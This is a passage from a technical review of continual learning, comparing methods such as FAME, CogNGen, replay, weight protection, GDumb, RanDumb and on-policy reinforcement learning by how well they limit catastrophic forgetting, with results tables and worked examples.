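Putting memory and new learning in different networks can keep the two remedies from conflicting. In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called FAME. One network, the fast learner, handles the current task. When the task ends, a second network, the meta learner, trains to imitate the behaviour learned on every task so far. It uses stored states and actions, which in the experiments amounted to 1% or 2% of each task's data.

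The meta learner holds the old skills, so the fast learner can start again from random weights without losing them. At the start of each task, FAME briefly tries the previous fast learner, the meta learner and a random network as starting points, and keeps whichever earns the most reward. On a set of simplified Atari games, it chose the meta learner 95.1% of the time when it had played the game before. For new games, it more often started from random weights.

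FAME measures forgetting by how much the new policy differs from the old one, weighting each state by how often the old policy visited it. Suppose the old policy spent 90% of its time in one room, the new policy spends 5% of its time there, and the two differ by 1 in that room and by 0 elsewhere. Forgetting is then 0.9. Weighting by the new policy's visits instead would give 0.05 and miss most of the forgetting.

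Sun and colleagues tested FAME on sequences of ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, the collection on which Continual World is based:

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting, in points | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3.7% | 42.7 | −0.27 |
| PackNet | 49.1% | 0 | −0.19 |
| FAME, better version | 76.7% | 2.3 | 0.00 |

PackNet did much worse here than in Continual World, but the task sequences differ, so the two scores are not directly comparable. FAME's lead over PackNet comes from learning new tasks better. Its forward transfer of zero means it learned them about as quickly as an agent starting from scratch, so old knowledge didn't slow its learning but didn't help much either. Unlike PackNet, FAME stores some old data. It also needs information about when each task begins and ends.

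### A maze agent with a table of memories

Ororbia and Kelly (2022), in *Maze Learning using a Hyperdimensional Predictive Processing Cognitive Architecture*, store experiences individually. Their agent, CogNGen, combines predictive-coding networks, which learn by a Hebbian-like rule, with a memory in which each row holds a short sequence of experiences. To recall something, the memory adds up all its rows, $m_i$, after weighting each by its similarity to the current input, x:

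$$\text{recalled memory} = \sum_i (x \cdot m_i)^{100}\,m_i$$

A row with a similarity of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.00003, so close matches dominate.

CogNGen also has a gate, which controls what enters a small working memory. At each step the agent chooses a movement and an internal action: ignore the current view, or store it in slot 1 or slot 2. It learns to make both choices from rewards, which include a bonus for reaching states that its predictive network did not predict and a penalty for returning to states it has already seen in the same attempt.

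Ororbia and Kelly trained it on four maze tasks in which the agent sees only nearby tiles and earns a reward only at the goal. They compared it with DQN and with two DQN agents that earn extra rewards for exploring:

| Agent | Empty room | Three rooms | Locked door | Memory task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 99.5% | 0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| DQN with random network distillation | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 48.5% |
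| DQN with BeBold | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 48.0% |
| CogNGen | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 98.5% |

In the memory task, the agent sees a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards the matching object. The other agents had no working memory, so at the junction they could only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. CogNGen did better than they did, which shows that working memory helps, but only a comparison with a recurrent network could show an advantage for its Hebbian parts. On the other tasks, CogNGen matched the two exploring agents, even though they received exact map coordinates and it did not.

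The experiment does not test forgetting, because CogNGen learned each maze task separately. It also trained on batches replayed from a memory of up to a million experiences. Once that memory is full, new experiences replace the oldest, so a long sequence of tasks would eventually push out experiences from the early tasks.

### Keeping experience outside the weights

*A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition via Hebbian Learning* points out that replacing the power of 100 in CogNGen's memory with a softmax gives the same calculation as an attention layer in a transformer. A language model can therefore use past experience from its input without changing its weights. Many agents now do this by saving notes, instructions or past solutions as text and adding the relevant ones to the model's input for each new task. A user can delete one bad entry without affecting the others.

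Interference can still happen when the agent reads the wrong entry. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave agents 12 rounds of code-repair tasks from several recurring families. Instructions from one family could harm work on another. Retrieving only the current family's instructions raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816, although the instructions in memory were the same. In a larger test with 27 randomly ordered sequences, this agent beat one with a shared memory by 0.063 and one that never updated its memory by 0.055, so sharing memory was slightly worse than never updating it. The family label gates what the model reads, and the agent depends on it much as PackNet depends on a task label.

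*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on tasks including software engineering, forecasting and strategic games. Keeping the whole history in the model's input worked better than dedicated memory systems. With every approach, agents often relied too much on their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. A full history also eventually becomes too long for a model to read at once.

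In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks measure this kind of learning poorly. If earlier tasks don't help with later ones, a good memory looks no better than a bad one. They built sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which parts of earlier solutions are useful later, and compared them with ordinary sequences that do not guarantee this. Memory designs showed clearer differences on the sequences designed for reuse than on the ordinary ones, where they were barely distinguishable.

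An agent with fixed weights can only combine new text with abilities the model already has. *Learning, Fast and Slow* therefore updates both the text in the model's input, for fast, task-specific learning, and the weights, for slower learning. On reasoning tasks, this method needed as little as a third of the training examples that reinforcement learning on the weights alone required. The models also stayed closer to their original behaviour and forgot less. After learning one task, they adapted better to the next than models trained only through their weights, so in this case reducing forgetting also helped to preserve plasticity.

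## Comparison with replay, weight protection and pretraining

The designers of competitive and gated networks usually chose and tuned the methods they compared against, so their comparisons may favour the new design. Van de Ven and colleagues gave many methods similar networks and training schedules, and tested each one in all three settings when the method allowed it.

### The three settings compared

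The comparisons used Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. On Split CIFAR-100, every method used the same image-processing layers, which were pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen. All other hidden units and outputs could learn.

The table adds two methods to those already described. Learning without forgetting (LwF) records the old network's outputs for the new task's images and trains the network to keep producing them, without storing data from earlier tasks. The generative classifier trains a separate model of each class and picks the class whose model fits the image best. Stored replay kept 100 images per class. All figures are percentages.

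| Method | Digits: task | Digits: domain | Digits: class | Photos: task | Photos: domain | Photos: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Random gates (XdG) | 99.1 | – | – | 69.9 | – | – |
| Separate small networks | 99.6 | – | – | 76.8 | – | – |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| SI | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
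| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay of stored images | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 99.6 | 97.3 | 94.4 | 79.1 | 30.3 | 25.8 |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.8 | – | – | 46.8 |
| All tasks together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

Almost every method does well on the digits when it is given a task label. Without the label, EWC and SI lose most of their advantage, and in the class-incremental setting they barely outperform an unprotected network. Replay is the only approach that ranks among the best in all three settings.

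Random gates need the label, so they have no scores in the other two settings. Even with the label, they scored 7 points below separate networks on the photographs, although the ten separate networks together had only as many weights as the gated network. Van de Ven and colleagues used the gates without the weight protection that Masse and colleagues found necessary for long sequences, so combining the two might have raised the score. Only LwF and brain-inspired replay clearly beat the separate networks on the photographs, by about 2 points each.

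### Why the border between two classes needs both classes

EWC preserves what a network learned about each task, but a class-incremental test also asks questions that no task covered. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, then cows from horses, and each pair trains only its own two outputs. If z is an output's score, the probability of "cat" within its pair is

$$P(\text{cat} \mid x, \text{cat or dog}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}})}}$$

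Only the difference between the scores matters. Lowering both by the same amount leaves the training loss unchanged, but it can change the answer when all four animals compete. For one picture of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Cow | Horse | Probability of cat within its pair | Choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 88% | Cat |
| Cat and dog both lowered by 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 88% | Cow |

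Neither task's data favours one row over the other. Weight protection can preserve whatever scores the network already has, and sparse updating can do the same by leaving the old weights unchanged, but neither method provides information about where the border between cats and cows should be.

When all the outputs stay active during training, as in the class-incremental tests by van de Ven and colleagues, the network learns to compare old and new classes from examples of only the new ones. If it learned cats first and is now learning cows, each picture of a cow lowers the score for "cat", and there are no pictures of cats to raise it.

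Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that learning such borders may require either replay or template-based classification. Replay puts old and new classes in the same training batch, so the loss can compare them. Template-based classification learns a description of each class separately and compares the descriptions when a test image arrives.

Training directly on stored images helped much more than using them to constrain updates. A-GEM, a variant of gradient episodic memory, had the same stored images as ordinary replay but used them only to block updates that would increase the loss on them. In the class-incremental setting, it reached 65.1% on the digits and 20.4% on the photographs, compared with 88.8% and 37.6% for ordinary replay.

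Many competitive systems classify an input by comparing it with stored templates. A prototype network measures the input's distance to prototypes from all tasks on the same scale, so it can separate classes it never saw together. The fruit-fly model similarly learns each class's weights from that class alone. Using templates may explain why such systems do well in class-incremental tests where EWC fails. Sparse updating helps keep the templates intact, but the system still has to compare them to separate the classes.

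The argument does not rule out class-incremental learning with other methods. In class-incremental tests by Bricken and colleagues, which used frozen ImageNet features, EWC did far better than an unprotected network. Good features may already separate the classes enough for one-sided training to find a usable boundary. Van de Ven and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and say only that replay or templates "might be unavoidable".

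### GDumb

If replay works because it stores examples, a network might not need to learn continually. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) tested this possibility. Its method stores a small sample with the classes as balanced as possible. When it has to classify something, it trains a network from scratch on that sample alone.

Prabhu and colleagues found that GDumb was more accurate than recent continual-learning methods in almost all their experiments, often by large margins. It was more accurate even in settings that the other methods were designed for.

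GDumb's limits as a continual learner do not weaken it as a control. If a replay method scores lower than GDumb with the same store, the result does not show that the method's earlier training adds anything useful to the stored examples. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) objects that GDumb is hardly a continual learner, because nothing it learns on one task helps it learn the next. Retraining for every update can also take a lot of computation.

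GDumb also has a clear limit, shown in the comparison below. The networks saw one class at a time, in a single pass, and had to choose among all the classes at the end. The replay methods could store 500 images. In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) took most of these scores from an earlier study and added their own method, RanDumb.

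| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.1% | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| SI | 12.7% | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Replay of stored images | 84.4% | 40.6% | 12.5% |
| GDumb | 91.0% | 50.7% | 8.2% |
| RanDumb | 98.3% | 55.6% | 28.6% |
| All classes together, one pass | 98.3% | 74.2% | 33.0% |

GDumb beats ordinary replay when there are ten classes and it can store 50 images of each. With 100 classes it can store only five of each, and replay does better because its network has also learned from images that were not stored.

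### Random features and class averages

RanDumb stores no images and never trains its features. It multiplies the pixels by fixed random numbers and takes sines and cosines of the results, which gives it about 25,000 features, φ(x). For each class it keeps a running average, $\mu_i$, and for all the data it keeps a covariance matrix, S, which records how the features vary together. It then chooses the class with the smallest distance

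$$d_i = (\phi(x)-\mu_i)^T S^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_i)$$

The matrix gives less weight to features that vary a great deal. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.04. Class A has an average of (0, 0), class B has an average of (2, 0.6), and a new input is (1.8, 0.1). The input is much closer to B in ordinary distance. But its squared adjusted distance is 1.06 from A and 6.26 from B, because it differs from B by 0.5 in the second feature, which is large compared with that feature's usual variation.

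RanDumb ends with the same classifier whether the classes arrive one at a time or shuffled together, apart from rounding, because averages do not depend on the order of the data. It can still confuse classes, but new training does not overwrite old knowledge.

Like the fruit-fly model, RanDumb uses a fixed random expansion and keeps a separate summary of each class. However, its features do not compete, and all of them are active for every image. Its results show that a system can avoid forgetting without sparse activity, provided it does not train its features.

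The method stores no images, but it still uses a lot of memory. A covariance matrix for 25,000 features has 625 million entries, which take 2.5 GB at the usual 32 bits each. The entire CIFAR-10 training set takes about 0.15 GB, so a replay method could store every image about 16 times in the same memory.

The matrix is much smaller with pretrained features, because a typical image network produces only 768. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues replaced the random features with the output of a frozen network trained on a large version of ImageNet, then added classes one at a time. They compared RanDumb with RanPAC, which puts a random projection between the frozen features and the classifier, and with SLCA, which keeps training the image network.

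| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLCA | 86.8% | 54.2% | 82.1% | 18.2% |
| RanPAC, improved version | 89.4% | 69.4% | 89.6% | 57.3% |
| RanDumb on frozen features | 86.8% | 64.9% | 88.5% | 67.1% |
| All classes together | 93.8% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 86.9% |

The methods with frozen features matched or beat SLCA on all four datasets. The random projection helped less consistently. RanPAC beat RanDumb on three of these datasets but scored almost 10 points lower on cars.

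Much of the performance came from pretraining, since the image network had learned to distinguish many objects before the sequence began. On ordinary photographs and birds, the frozen features came within 7 points of training on all the classes together. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, the gap was about 17 to 22 points. A method that could improve its features without forgetting could gain the most on this kind of data.

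### Comparing methods with equal resources

Given these baselines, it is unclear how much sparse updating contributes when every method has the same features, memory and computation. No experiment described here controls all three for the main competitive methods, but several control one of them.

Bricken and colleagues tested their methods on the same frozen features. Sparse distributed memory beat the unprotected network by 50 points but beat well-tuned EWC by only 6. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. A class-average classifier on the same features would be another useful control.

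Without pretraining, the most directly comparable methods are RanDumb and HebbCL, the Hebbian network that freezes its trained units. Both learn from pixels and store no images. In class-incremental tests, HebbCL scored 5 points lower than RanDumb on the digits and almost 15 points lower on CIFAR-10. The comparison is unequal in memory because RanDumb keeps a large covariance matrix, but the result casts doubt on how much HebbCL gains by learning its features.

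Replay may also use less memory than a gated system that needs many extra weights, such as active dendrites with a segment for every task. In the tests by van de Ven and colleagues, 100 stored images of each digit take about 0.8 MB, less than half as much as the network's weights. The 10,000 stored photographs take about 31 MB, roughly as much as the network trained on them. Replay is still unsuitable where privacy rules forbid keeping the data.

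Computation is harder to compare. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) rate the computation needed for training as medium for replay and low for separate modules for each task. These ratings are broad judgements rather than measurements. Sparse activity doesn't necessarily reduce computation, because a k-winner layer normally has to calculate every unit's activity before it can find the winners.

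Available results suggest that sparse updating is most useful when a network must keep learning by gradient descent. If fixed features separate the classes, simple averages can retain old knowledge without sparse updating. The evidence from sparse memory finetuning in language models is still mixed.

### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining may also make the whole network more resistant to forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal write in *RL's Razor* (2025) that larger models and more pretraining data improve robustness, although forgetting remains a problem. They cite studies including a 2023 paper by Luo and colleagues on language models.

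*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that a later version of the same paper found the opposite, with forgetting of domain knowledge and reasoning getting worse as models grew. Larger models often start with higher scores, so their absolute loss could be larger even if they keep a greater share of their abilities. It is therefore unsettled whether scale reduces forgetting, at least in finetuned language models.

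A modest increase in model size also did not reliably prevent forgetting in a direct test. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Training settings affected forgetting at both sizes, and the larger model still forgot catastrophically with some settings and very little with others.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised finetuning

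The kind of training may matter as much as size. Supervised finetuning trains a language model to reproduce example answers, usually written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers call this "on-policy" training because the data comes from the current model.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised finetuning on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and on picking up objects with a 7-billion-parameter robot model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning left old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised finetuning degraded them much more for the same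 performance on the new task.

They explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers. They measure this as the KL divergence between the original model, $\pi_0$, and the new one, π, on inputs from the new task:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \parallel \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Two new models can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how far they have moved:

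| | A | B | C | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After strengthening its own correct answers | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| After training on examples that all use B | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 2.19 |

Both trained models are right 98% of the time, but the last one has also unlearned a good answer. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model because it starts from answers the model already gives.

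This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test with digits and clothing images, and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the set of correct labels that would change the small network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage did not depend on rewards.

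Sparse updates don't seem to explain why models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning. Earlier work had found that this training changes only a small share of a model's weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity to a low-precision number format, which rounds very small changes to zero. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared but performance stayed the same. The size of the weight changes was also a poor predictor of forgetting.

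*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in two families of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused forgetting. Generating new answers with the current model at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, which supports the view that the training data must be updated as the model changes.

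*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers another explanation, based on a simple mathematical model of classification. Even if every example answer is correct, supervised training also teaches the model to copy the answers' style, and this can shift the boundary between correct and incorrect answers on older tasks.

### Replies on learning rates and internal changes

Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the reported difference comes from choosing training settings only for performance on the new task. In one test of supervised finetuning on tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new skill by 1 point but kept the score on old abilities 9 points higher. In a setting used by Chen, Razin and colleagues, supervised finetuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss of other abilities.

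Joshi and colleagues also compared ordinary supervised finetuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method from Shenfeld and others. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a copy that has seen the example answer guides its correction. To choose the settings for both methods, they added the gain on the new task to the change in old abilities. All figures are in percentage points.

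| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: old abilities lost | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: old abilities lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised finetuning was competitive on science and tool use, but self-distillation was better on the bar exam and worked well over a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore still has an advantage, though a smaller and less general one than the earlier comparisons suggested. The reply does not fully refute *RL's Razor*, which had already compared the best results from many settings.

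Joshi and colleagues observed most of the losses on tests that required the model to write something, such as code or mathematics. Multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable, so some of the apparent forgetting may be difficulty producing an answer rather than loss of knowledge.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) questions whether distance from the original model explains retention. In the experiment, a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more old abilities than a supervised one, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger. It also preserved 68% of the attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of a text) in the original model's circuit for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised model.

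This is weaker evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues than it seems. Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe measuring KL on the old tasks, whereas the earlier result concerns KL on the new task. They used only one 3-billion-parameter model. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model instead of the original one, so their experiment tests reinforcement learning after supervised finetuning.

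Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting, even with a fixed set of questions. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the useful training data changes as the model improves. A question provides no learning signal when the model's answers to it are all right or all wrong, so the model can drift away from something it has learned without immediately being corrected.

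To isolate this effect, they saved successful answers from reinforcement learning and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. In one coding test, the model fell an average of 12.4 points below its best earlier performance on each problem with the original order and 4.3 points with shuffling. It solved 71.2% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts with the original order and 77.6% with shuffling. Both versions used the same answers, so the order caused the difference.

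Replaying earlier successes reduced forgetting in all six of their supervised tests and also helped during reinforcement learning. Replay is also used in practice. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super, an open language model, with a mixture of new data, some of its original training data and answers generated by the unmodified model.

### The mechanisms side by side

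The table lists a substantial test in which each mechanism succeeded, though often this means it did better than an unprotected network, not that it came close to training on all the data at once. The tests differ too much to rank the methods by their scores.

| Mechanism | Task label needed at test time? | Stores data or grows? | Largest successful test | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing prototype networks | No | Adds units; may replay prototypes | 50 household objects in video: 86.1% with replay | Prototypes drift, or the network grows too large |
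| Hebbian units that freeze | No | Adds units | Class-incremental CIFAR-10: 40.9% | Features are too weak for complex images |
| Sparse codes on frozen features | No | Neither, but needs a wide layer | Class-incremental CIFAR-100: 41% | Similar inputs share units; changing features can leave units dead |
| Sparse memory finetuning | No | Stores counts of memory use | 1,000 facts in a 1.3-billion-parameter language model | Learns too little, or changes slots that old facts need |
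| Random gates with weight protection | Yes | Stores gates and weight importance | 500 permuted-digit tasks: 90.7% | Cannot choose the sub-network without a label; little transfer |
| Learned masks and pruning | Usually | Stores masks or task numbers | 100 ImageNet tasks: 89.6% with a label | Runs out of free weights, or selects the wrong mask |
| Gates computed from input or context | No | Varies; may store task averages or old inputs | 600 handwritten characters: 63.8% after pretraining the gates | Sends similar inputs through the wrong units |
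| Competitive task selection with gates | No | Adds a block or context for each task | Six tasks from three image datasets: 71.6%, with doubts about task labels | Misses a task change or depends on grouped test images |
| Weight protection alone | No, but works best with one | Stores importance values | 100 ImageNet tasks with separate outputs: 54.9% | Cannot learn borders between classes from different tasks |
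| Replay | No | Stores or generates old data | Reasoning tasks in language models of up to about 3 billion parameters | Too few examples per class; storage and privacy limits |
| Class averages on frozen features | No | Stores one average per class and shared statistics | CIFAR-100, one class at a time: 86.8% | Cannot learn distinctions missing from the features |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | No | Neither, but needs a way to score answers | Language models of up to 8 billion parameters | Loses solutions it stops practising |
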